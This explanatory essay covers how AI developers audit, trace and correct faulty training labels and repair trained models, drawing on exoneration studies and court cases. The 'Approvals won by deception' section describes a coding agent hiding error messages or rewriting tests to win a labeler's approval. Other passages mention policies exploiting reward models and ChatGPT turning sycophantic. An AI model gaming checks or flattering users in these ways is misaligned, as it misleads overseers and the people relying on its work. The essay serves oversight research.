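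The National Registry of Exonerations has recorded more than 3,600 exonerations in the United States since 1989. This number is a poor measure of how often courts convict innocent people, because someone had to pursue each case, usually for years, and the evidence had to survive. Few people put that much work into overturning wrongful convictions for minor crimes such as shoplifting.

Virginia provides a better estimate because it tested evidence from cases that nobody had challenged. Mary Jane Burton, a scientist at the state laboratory, had taped pieces of swabs and stained cloth into her files in the 1970s and 1980s, before anyone could test them for DNA. After this evidence cleared three men, the governor ordered tests in a random sample of 31 old cases, which cleared two more. That is 6.5%, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 21%. The state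 then tested the rest.

Researchers at the Urban Institute analyzed the results in 2012. In about 5% of homicide and sexual assault convictions, the tests excluded the convicted person in a way that supported exoneration. For sexual assault alone, the figure was 8% of all convictions, or 15% of those with a clear test result. Using 8% as the error rate means counting every unclear result as a correct conviction, while using 15% means assuming that unclear cases resemble clear ones. A 2017 reanalysis estimated the rate at 11.6%.

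These estimates cover serious crimes in one state between 1973 and 1987, before DNA testing could prevent such mistakes. The researchers lacked complete trial records, and a stain from another man doesn't always prove innocence. DNA testing also can't settle cases in which both sides agree who was there but disagree about what happened, so the error rate in those cases could be higher or lower.

The study was possible only because Burton kept material that she couldn't test herself. The Law Commission has proposed a national archive to store trial evidence long-term. The equivalent for AI developers is to store complete outputs, tool logs and copies of the web pages a labeler consulted, because a future checker may be able to use them.

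### How many labels to audit

A random audit does for labels what Virginia did for convictions. Developers draw verdicts at random, including ones that nobody has questioned, and check them by a more expensive method. If p is the error rate and n is the number of items audited, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the example of 1,000 answers, 12.5% of the labeler's approvals were wrongful. If she keeps up this rate over a very large dataset, an audit of 400 approvals will find about 50 errors, with a margin of

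1.96 × √(0.125 × 0.875/400) ≈ 0.032

The developers could then report an error rate of 12.5%, give or take about 3 points.

If an audit finds no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is misleading. It is better to estimate the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce a clean result. If 1% of approvals were wrongful, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean audit of 300 items therefore suggests that the rate is below about 1%. For a clean audit of n items, the limit is about 3/n.

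| Items audited | Margin if 12.5% are wrongful | Upper limit if the audit finds no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.5 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±3.7 points | 1% |
| 400 | ±3.2 points | 0.75% |
| 1,600 | ±1.6 points | 0.19% |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many items. If a lawyer needs four hours for each answer, 400 answers take 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks.

Both columns cover only errors that the audit can detect. If the lawyer would notice just half of the wrongful approvals, a clean audit of 300 limits the true rate to about 2%. If she would miss all of them, as the labeler did, it sets no limit. Items she can't settle also make the rate uncertain. If she audits 400 answers and finds 40 faulty, 300 sound and 60 unclear, the rate of faulty answers in the sample is between 10% (if all 60 are sound) and 25% (if all 60 are faulty).

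Random audits are also poor at finding rare faults. If one approval in 1,000 contains a particular kind of error, an audit of 400 random items will miss it about two thirds of the time. Developers need about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is a serious weakness because training can make a rare but rewarded fault common. Targeted searches find such faults with less reviewing but, like a list of exonerations, they don't reveal the overall rate. A developer who wants to find rare faults and also estimate the overall rate will have to divide the budget between the two methods.

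### Judging after the consequences

Some of the best evidence about an answer comes from what happens when someone acts on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to change when overseers give feedback. In one setting, a chatbot advises a customer who wants a television with a certain feature. If the chatbot falsely suggests that a cheap television has the feature, the customer may rate the conversation highly and discover only at home that the feature is missing.

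Waiting for every customer to get home would be slow, so the researchers had a language model simulate the outcome. Before the overseer, also a language model, rated the chatbot, they told it what the customer had bought and whether the purchase met the customer's needs. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

They then tested the trained chatbots on people. Right after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and one trained on hindsight feedback. Once they learned what they had bought, nearly two thirds of the immediate-feedback chatbot's customers regretted their decision, compared with about a quarter of the hindsight-feedback chatbot's customers. On average, the immediate-feedback chatbot left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing, while the hindsight-feedback chatbot left them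 better off.

Liang and colleagues also argue that hindsight can help even if the model being trained simulates the outcomes, because the overseer no longer has to rely on a prediction that the model has influenced. But the simulation must include the consequence that matters. In the shopping experiment, the researchers knew which features each product had, but a simulator that treats a false citation as real will describe a lawyer who uses it and wins the case. Hindsight also helps little with harms that take years to appear or that affect someone other than the customer.

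### Correcting answer keys

Answer keys are closed verdicts that developers rely on heavily, both in training and in tests of finished models. *Humanity's Last Exam*, published in 2025, contains 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Its question reviewers didn't have to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Later that year, the research organization FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research and estimated that 29% of the answers conflicted with it. The exam's creators did their own review and estimated about 18% for such questions. Both estimates are high for an answer key, and the gap between them shows how much the estimated error rate depends on who does the audit.

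The way the exam was built probably increased its share of wrong answer keys. Its creators kept only questions that leading models had failed, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The exam then keeps 95 sound questions and all 50 bad ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%.

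A corrected answer key may need correcting again. SWE-bench uses automatic tests to judge whether models can fix real software problems. In 2024, 93 programmers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks for OpenAI and found that many descriptions were too vague and many tests could reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded 68% of the tasks and published 500 others as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33% on the new one. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its models often failed them, and reported that at least 59% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to all 500, because OpenAI had chosen the tasks where errors were most likely.

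Even in formal logic, where a computer can check a proof, someone still has to translate ordinary sentences into formulas. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) examined two widely used collections of such translations and found errors in 117 of 275 reference formulas from FOLIO (42.5%) and 42 of 100 from MALLS. Most of the wrong formulas were valid logic but didn't mean what the sentence meant, for example because they left out a condition.

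The researchers corrected the formulas and retested three language models. Measured accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, and the strongest model gained the most. Many of its correct translations had counted as wrong under the old keys. Ambiguity was another problem in MALLS, where 51% of the sentences had more than one defensible translation but the key allowed only one.

Brunello and colleagues also tested whether a language model could direct human reviewers to likely errors. One model rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas in FOLIO, so a rejection was a good reason to recheck a formula. With the model's guidance, reviewers had to check fewer than 20% of the items to bring the dataset to 90% accuracy, compared with more than 76% without it.

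Better targeting explains only part of the reduction in human review. FOLIO started at 57.5% accuracy and needed to gain 32.5 points, but people who review 20% of the items can add at most 20. The rest had to come from formulas that the model rewrote and nobody checked. Developers who use this method are therefore trusting the model to write corrections as well as to choose which items people review, and they still need a random audit of the items it left alone.

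### Finding out why a verdict was wrong

When a check contradicts a label, either may be wrong. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta handles such disputes for chatbots that answer businesses' customers. A person and a model judge first assess each sampled conversation separately. If they disagree, a more skilled reviewer decides after seeing both verdicts and the model's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them.

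The dispute then leads to one of three repairs:

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The person made a mistake | She overlooked that the chatbot had asked for the same order number twice | Correct the label and retrain her or change her assignment |
| The guidelines were unclear | They don't say whether passing the customer to a human counts as success | Revise the guidelines |
| The model judge made a mistake | It accepted a delivery time that contradicts the shop's own policy | Improve the judge's instructions or information |

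The second repair can affect many closed verdicts. If a transfer is a failure under the new guidelines, developers may need to review every earlier label that marked one as a success. They can find those labels only if they recorded which version of the guidelines each labeler used.

Meta also keeps sets of reference labels and mixes some into the labelers' ordinary work without telling them. It adds newly settled cases to these sets, which keeps them closer to what customers currently ask. A separate fixed set lets developers compare new versions of the judge on the same items.

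Luo and Gao measure accuracy with J, the quantity used earlier for how strongly verdicts favor correct answers over faulty ones. The model judge had been in use for more than a year when Meta first audited it on live conversations, and its individual parts had looked acceptable. In that audit, J was −0.022 for failures that were the chatbot's own fault, which is no better than chance. After several rounds of repairs, J was 0.550.

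If the true failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, the measured rate falls by 5.5 percentage points with a judge whose J is 0.550, and doesn't change with one whose J is zero. However, the guidelines, the labelers, the judge and the audited conversations all changed during this period, so the study can't show which repairs helped. Accuracy also stopped improving after a few months.

Later, the human labels stopped disagreeing with the audit altogether. Luo and Gao treat this as a failure of the measurement, not as proof that the labelers had become perfect. An audit that never disagrees with the labelers may have come to contain the same errors.

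The first step has a similar weakness. If the person and the model judge agree, their verdict stands, so an error they share never leads to a dispute. Developers who copy this workflow should therefore also send a random sample of agreed verdicts to a checker with better information.

### Approvals won by deception

A policy may get a labeler's approval by interfering with the labeler's ability to judge it. In law, the worst interference of this kind is called fraud on the court, and a special rule applies to it. The leading case is *Hazel-Atlas Glass Co. v. Hartford-Empire Co.* (1944).

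In the 1920s, Hartford-Empire wanted a patent on a way of feeding glass into molds, but the Patent Office was reluctant. Hartford's officials and lawyers wrote an article praising the method and persuaded a union president, William Clarke, to pose as its author. Hartford got the patent and sued a competitor, Hazel-Atlas. In 1932 an appeals court quoted the article in its decision for Hartford. Hazel-Atlas suspected the truth, but Clarke told its investigator that he had written every word. Hazel-Atlas gave up and paid Hartford $1 million, and Hartford then paid Clarke $8,000.

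Proof emerged in 1941, during a government case against Hartford. The appeals court still refused to reopen its decision, partly because Hazel-Atlas could have investigated sooner and partly because the article hadn't been the main basis for the ruling. The Supreme Court rejected both reasons. The fraud had also injured the public, so protection from it couldn't depend on the victim's diligence. Hartford had gone to great trouble to get the article before the court, so it couldn't claim that the article had made no difference. Hartford also couldn't defend itself by showing that the article was accurate, because, as Justice Black wrote, "Truth needs no disguise." Rule 60 preserves the courts' power to set aside such judgments and sets no fixed deadline.

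The same reasoning suggests that an approval should lose all protection when the model misled the labeler. If a coding agent hides an error message or rewrites the tests she relies on, her approval is worthless as evidence because it was based on false information about the work. Developers can discard it without showing that the code is bad or asking whether she should have noticed.

Developers also have a reason to go further and count the attempt as a failure. If they only arranged a new and fair review, an agent that tampered with the tests would have nothing to lose, because it would keep its approval if nobody noticed and otherwise get the verdict it deserved anyway. The Supreme Court didn't give Hartford a new hearing either, but restored the trial court's original decision against it. As Baum's argument about imperfect monitoring implies, such a penalty works only if developers detect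 tampering often enough. Otherwise, it may teach the agent to hide its tampering better.

The Supreme Court stressed that Hartford had carried out a deliberate plan, and distinguished this from a case in which a witness may have lied. A model, by contrast, may hide error messages merely because training rewarded clean logs. Courts need to consider intent because they assign blame, but a developer deciding whether to trust a label can judge by the effect on the labeler alone.

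The rule still needs a limit, because a confident tone can mislead people too, and few approvals would stand if every persuasive answer counted as deception. One workable limit is to count an output as deceptive only if it removed or falsified something the labeler used to check it. An invented quotation from a court decision would count, but an overconfident summary of a real decision would not. If the summary turns out to be wrong, developers can still correct the verdict under the ordinary rule for new evidence.

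## Carrying a corrected verdict into a trained model

Correcting a label in a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Training has used the old label to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, and the model does not use the dataset when it answers. A court that sets aside a verdict, by contrast, can also order a prison to release someone or a company to return money.

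Correcting one label and then retraining may also achieve little. Suppose a reward model learns from 100 comparisons between a sound answer and one with a false citation, and the labelers preferred the flawed answer 73 times. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the flawed answer scores log(73/27), or 0.99 points, higher than the sound one. If the developers correct one of those 73 verdicts, the gap is still log(72/28), or 0.94. With β = 0.1, the best policy then favors the flawed answer by a factor of about 13,000 instead of 21,000. The developers would have to correct 24 of the 73 verdicts for the sound answer to score higher.

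A correction therefore has to reach similar labels, the reward model and the policy as well as the label itself.

### Judgments and precedents

A court's decision can bind the parties as a judgment and guide later cases as a precedent. Courts can change either effect without changing the other, and when they overrule a precedent, they usually leave the old judgments standing.

The leading American case is *Teague v. Lane* (1989). An all-white jury in Illinois had convicted Frank Teague, who was Black, after the prosecutor used all ten of his optional challenges to exclude Black people. Teague asked the Supreme Court for a new rule on how lawyers choose juries. The Court refused to consider it because his conviction was already final, so the rule would not have helped him. New rules of criminal procedure apply to cases still on appeal, but generally not to closed ones. *Teague* made exceptions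 for "watershed" rules essential to a fair trial and for rules that put someone's conduct beyond the state's power to punish.

In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that state juries must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. Thedrick Edwards was serving life in Louisiana after a non-unanimous jury convicted him. In *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021), the Court ruled six to three that the new rule did not apply to him. It also abolished the watershed exception, under which a major new rule of procedure could apply to old convictions, because no rule had qualified for it in 32 years. States may still apply the unanimity rule to old convictions, and Oregon's highest court later did so.

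When a developer corrects a label, the trained model keeps the rule it learned. The reverse happens when a court overrules a precedent, which changes the rule but leaves the old judgments in place.

The reasons for *Teague* mostly don't apply to labels. Retrying old cases is expensive, and witnesses die or forget, but a stored answer doesn't change. The distinction between substantive and procedural rules is still useful when a company changes its labeling guidelines. If the new guidelines change what counts as a good answer, old labels that conflict with them are wrong, and the developers should redo them. If the guidelines only change the procedure, for example by requiring two labelers instead of one, most old labels may still be right, and the developers can check this with a random audit.

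Caputo compares precedent with training data in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025). Judges and AI models both find patterns in past decisions and extend them to new situations, and those decisions may support several answers. He also cites a legal scholar's point that a system of precedent makes judges follow some decisions they disagree with.

The comparison with legal precedent works well for how past decisions guide new ones, but less well for how people undo past decisions. A judge who learns that a higher court has overruled a case can stop citing it that day, but a language model has no list of the labels behind an answer, and announcing that a label no longer counts doesn't remove its effect.

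### Correcting the labels

Once developers suspect that a comparison is wrong, they can flip it, so that the rejected answer becomes the chosen one, or remove it. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One of the best used six existing reward models as a committee and flagged a label if more than half of them disagreed with it. Yeh and Li then trained Llama3-8B on each version of four datasets and had another reward model score its answers:

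| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged labels removed | Flagged labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged labels improved results on all four datasets, but flipping them made results worse on three. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged comparisons in HelpSteer2 and found that many had a vague prompt that led to two poor answers, so neither ranking was right. Other flagged labels were already correct. However, the scores come from a reward model, so an error that the reward model shared with the committee would not show up in them.

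To find other labels with the same fault, developers can search by source, if they recorded it, or by effect. A search by effect uses influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence = −gᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i, which describes how that example pushes each parameter. The vector g is the gradient of the loss on a small set of trusted examples. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. A large positive result means that giving example i more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set.

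*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to look for labelers who favored long answers. Its trusted set contained comparisons in which the better answer was also short. In the original Anthropic data, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

Of the other 53 suspicious labels, 38 were correct and 15 were ties. Flipping all 100 would correct 47 labels but make 38 correct ones wrong, which helps explain why removing suspicious labels is often safer. In a separate test with planted errors, however, flipping the labels the method flagged and retraining the reward model improved its accuracy on the trusted set.

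For 100,000 comparisons, Min and colleagues needed only about 11 hours to compute and compress the gradients and another 92 seconds to calculate the scores. As few as 50 trusted examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data and show the fault in question. Someone would therefore have to know that labelers overlook false citations before building a trusted set to expose that error.

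### Refitting the reward model

Developers can retrain a reward model from its original starting point on the corrected data. This is usually the easiest part of the repair, because a reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't have to generate any answers.

The old comparisons may not be enough, though, because a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model gives answers unlike those the labelers saw. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds of training, each with new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. A large reward model stood in for the labelers, so the researchers could score answers directly by the standard that produced the comparisons. Refitting the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size, but it takes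 more compute each round because the dataset keeps growing.

Deleting bad examples does not reliably remove what they taught. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to make four language models more willing to say that a question has no known answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the example answers in the training data, then retrained each model from the same starting point. Deleting the examples that seemed to discourage this behavior, or doubling the weight of those that seemed to encourage it, had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the selected answers with statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer" consistently increased it, and did so more than replacing random ones.

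This seems to conflict with Yeh and Li's finding that removing flagged comparisons works better than flipping their labels. But Luo and colleagues knew what the new answers should say, whereas a committee that flags a comparison may be wrong about it. A reasonable policy is to remove a label that is only suspect and to replace one when someone has established the right label. The two experiments also used different kinds of training, so comparing their results is only suggestive.

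### Repairing the policy

The policy is the hardest part to correct. Developers can retrain it from its starting model, continue training it with the corrected reward, try to remove what it learned from the wrong verdict, or go back to an earlier version.

The formula for the best policy shows why continuing can fall short. Suppose developers train a policy with a faulty reward r_old, then continue with the corrected reward r_new and penalize drift from the policy they already have. That policy now takes the place of the starting model in the formula, so the result is

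π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((r_old(y) + r_new(y))/β)

Training the existing policy further on a corrected reward, r_new, adds to the effect of the old reward, r_old, rather than replacing it. If r_old scored an answer with a false citation 1 point above a sound one, and r_new scores it 1 point below, the two cancel. The policy then gives the two answers in the same proportions as the starting model did, instead of learning to prefer the sound one. Restarting from the starting model and training only on r_new removes the effect of r_old entirely.

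Developers could also continue training but measure drift from the original model. The best policy is then the same as after a restart, but it may be hard to reach. With β = 0.1, the faulty training has made the sound answer about 22,000 times less likely than the other one, so the model will rarely produce it and training will rarely be able to reward it.

The experiments by Wolf and colleagues support restarting from the original checkpoint each round, which produced the most reliable policies. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy failed to recover after exploiting the reward model, partly because their answers had become less varied. Averaging the old policy's parameters with those of its starting point helped, but the worst cases still did not recover. The policies had only 410 million parameters and the labelers were simulated, so the size of the effect could differ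 in current models.

Restarting repeats all the reinforcement learning, so developers would like to remove only what the model learned from the bad verdicts, which is called machine unlearning. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compared five unlearning methods on image classifiers trained with wrong labels. On a set of 310,000 food photographs, about 20% of them mislabeled, the best method gave the bad examples random labels and trained the model briefly on the whole set. It reached 73.1% accuracy in 41 minutes. Retraining without the bad examples took 422 minutes and was 1.1 points more accurate.

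Removing mislabeled examples can also do harm. In one test, some of the training images fit none of the categories and had arbitrary labels. A classifier trained on all the images was 95.1% accurate, while one retrained without the mislabeled images was 91.0% accurate, apparently because those images had still taught the first classifier something about what pictures look like. Similarly, an answer with a false citation may still teach a model good grammar. Santana and Cordeiro measured only accuracy on new images, so the savings may not carry over to a language model's habits.

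Unlearning also requires knowing which examples to forget, and in reinforcement learning these are the policy's own outputs. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether existing methods can find them. He trained a small language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving extra reward to some of the outputs that did so. In a similar earlier setup, the rewarded outputs had clearly taught the habit, because retraining without them reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random outputs had no effect.

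The tracing methods found the training steps in which the model had learned something, but not the outputs responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without any information about the habit, worked about as well. When Nautiyal scored individual outputs, the results changed between training runs, and even between two sets of outputs from the same model. A log kept during training would have identified the rewarded outputs exactly.

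Restoring an earlier version of the model is the quickest repair. OpenAI did this in 2025 after an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. Willison (2025) compares the company's later explanation to a good report on a service outage. Rolling back works only if developers notice the fault soon and still have a version from before it, and users lose whatever else the update improved.

A fault can also spread to other models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several of the company's models began overusing the words "goblin" and "gremlin". A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favored answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin". The habit then appeared in responses without that personality, and outputs containing it ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5.

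OpenAI removed the reward that encouraged mentions of goblins and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and kept mentioning them. The company had to add an instruction against this to its coding tool's prompt. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to search for, but a tendency to invent citations could spread in the same way and could not be found by searching for particular words.

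### Past decisions that the model can look up

Some systems store past decisions outside the model and retrieve similar ones for each new case. A correction to a stored decision takes effect the next time the system retrieves it, without retraining. Until someone corrects it, a wrong label can do a lot of damage.

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models decide refund and insurance requests under written policies. Each request was a close call and came with three past cases nearly identical to it. Changing the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model and the policies. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved a video game refund in none of six attempts when the past cases were marked "deny" and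 in all six when they were marked "approve".

The effect was 9 points instead of 43 when the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy. It was 4 points for requests that were mostly not close calls, also with past cases that resembled a different request.

The facts of the past cases also mattered, but in the opposite direction. When no decisions were recorded, DeepSeek approved the new request 26 points less often if the past cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial, possibly because the request looked weak beside stronger cases. A past case can therefore still skew the model's decisions after its label is corrected.

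Yao and colleagues then tested a safeguard on a collection of 468 past cases, after reversing 25% of the recorded decisions. Before the system showed a case, a second model decided it again from its facts, and the system displayed that decision instead of the recorded one. The researchers had aimed to reduce their measure of the damage by at least 70%. The four versions of the safeguard reduced it by an estimated 31% to 50%, though those reductions were uncertain.

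That measure also counted the checking model's own mistakes. In a further analysis, the researchers looked only at how far decisions moved in the direction of the reversed labels:

| What DeepSeek saw | Random labels reversed | Labels of the most retrieved cases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions | 18 points | 40 points |
| Recorded decisions, with an instruction to work out each case again | 11 points | 39 points |
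| Facts only | 3 points | 17 points |
| The checking model's decisions | −2 to 6 points | 5 to 10 points |

In this analysis, checking removed most of the damage. A majority vote over four attempts with the recorded decisions did not help, because all four were given the same wrong labels. The analysis may overstate the benefit of checking, since DeepSeek was one of the two checking models and had confirmed many of the original labels. A false citation would also be harder to correct from the stored answer alone.

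### Correcting verdicts by their source

Courts usually correct verdicts one at a time, but they have had to find another way when the same source of error affects thousands. In 2012 investigators discovered that Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston, had reported results for samples she hadn't tested and had contaminated others. She had worked on tens of thousands of cases, and nobody could tell which of her results were false.

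In 2014 the highest court in Massachusetts presumed misconduct in any case where the chemist Annie Dookhan had signed the drug certificate. People who had pleaded guilty still had to show, one by one, a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial had they known of the misconduct. This was far too slow, so in 2017 the court reversed the default and told prosecutors to drop every case they would not or could not prosecute again. Prosecutors kept a few hundred cases, and the court dismissed more than 21,000.

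A second chemist, Sonja Farak, had been taking drugs from a laboratory in Amherst, including reference samples that her colleagues relied on. In 2018 the court dismissed the cases in which she had tested the evidence, along with every case in which the laboratory had tested evidence from 2009 until it closed in 2013, whichever chemist did the testing.

In Britain the common source was the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, which sometimes showed that money was missing from a branch when it wasn't. Hundreds of people who ran or worked in branches were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting. In 2021 the Court of Appeal considered 42 appeals together, quashed 39 convictions and upheld three in which the Horizon data had not been essential. By early 2024, the courts had cleared only about a hundred people.

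Parliament then passed an act that quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland if they met conditions on the type of offense, its date, the person's connection to a post office business, and whether the branch was using Horizon at the time. Nobody had to show that Horizon had caused the error in a particular case. The government accepted that this would clear some guilty people and required applicants for compensation to declare that they were innocent. The act left out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, so a few people who had appealed early were worse off than those who had waited.

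In all of these cases, someone could list the affected verdicts because a record connected them to the source. A labeling system needs similar records:

| Source of the error | What identified the verdicts | What to record for each label |
|---|---|---|
| Dookhan's false results | Her signature on the certificate | The labeler, or the exact version of a model judge |
| Farak's tampering with shared material | The laboratory and the date | The answer key, instructions and AI suggestions the labeler used, with their versions |
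| Horizon's false shortfalls | The branch's software, the date and the type of offense | The labeling software, the tools available and the type of task |

These entries trace a label back to its source. Developers also need to record which reward models used the label, which policies those models trained, and which later models learned from the policies' outputs. They should keep the checkpoint from before each stage of training, because they can't restart the policy without it. A code can replace the labeler's name, as long as the same person always has the same code.

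### When a source-wide correction removes too much

Most of Dookhan's results were probably right, and many of the people whose cases were dismissed had probably possessed drugs. The court accepted this because wrongful convictions are so harmful and the state was responsible for the misconduct. The balance between discarding correct verdicts and keeping wrong ones should be different for a training set.

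Let q be the share of a source's labels that are wrong, v the value of a sound label, h the harm of a wrong one, and k the cost of checking a label reliably. The average value per label is then

- keep everything: (1 − q)v − qh
- discard everything: 0
- check everything and correct the errors: v − k

Discarding a label is better than keeping it if q is greater than v/(v + h). If a wrong label does as much harm as a sound one does good (h = v), the threshold for q is 50%. If it does three times as much harm (h = 3v), the threshold is 25%. Checking the label is better than discarding it if the cost of checking, k, is less than v, the value of a sound label. Checking is better than keeping the label unchecked if k is less than q(v + h). A reviewer who makes mistakes must also meet the earlier condition for reversing verdicts.

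In the example of 1,000 answers, the labeler approved 800, of which 12.5% were faulty. With v = 1 and h = 3, keeping all 800 approvals is worth 700 − 300 = 400, and discarding them all is worth nothing. But if all 100 faulty answers are among the 200 that cite court decisions, as in an earlier version of the example, developers can discard just those 200 and keep the other 600 approvals, which are worth 600. Discarding the 200 is also better than having a lawyer check them if each check costs more than a sound label is worth. Developers can make this choice only if they recorded which answers cited court decisions and what the labeler could look up.

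If they discard her approvals of answers with citations but keep her rejections of such answers, the model will learn from the remaining labels that citations are bad. Unless they can check her labels on these answers, it is safer to discard both the approvals and the rejections.

Some labels are valuable because few people could have given them. If one labeler wrote all the verdicts on answers in a minority language, discarding her work leaves the model with no feedback in that language. Discarding a labeler's verdicts on offensiveness can also remove a point of view. Developers have more reason to pay for checking labels from such a source, even if many of them are wrong.
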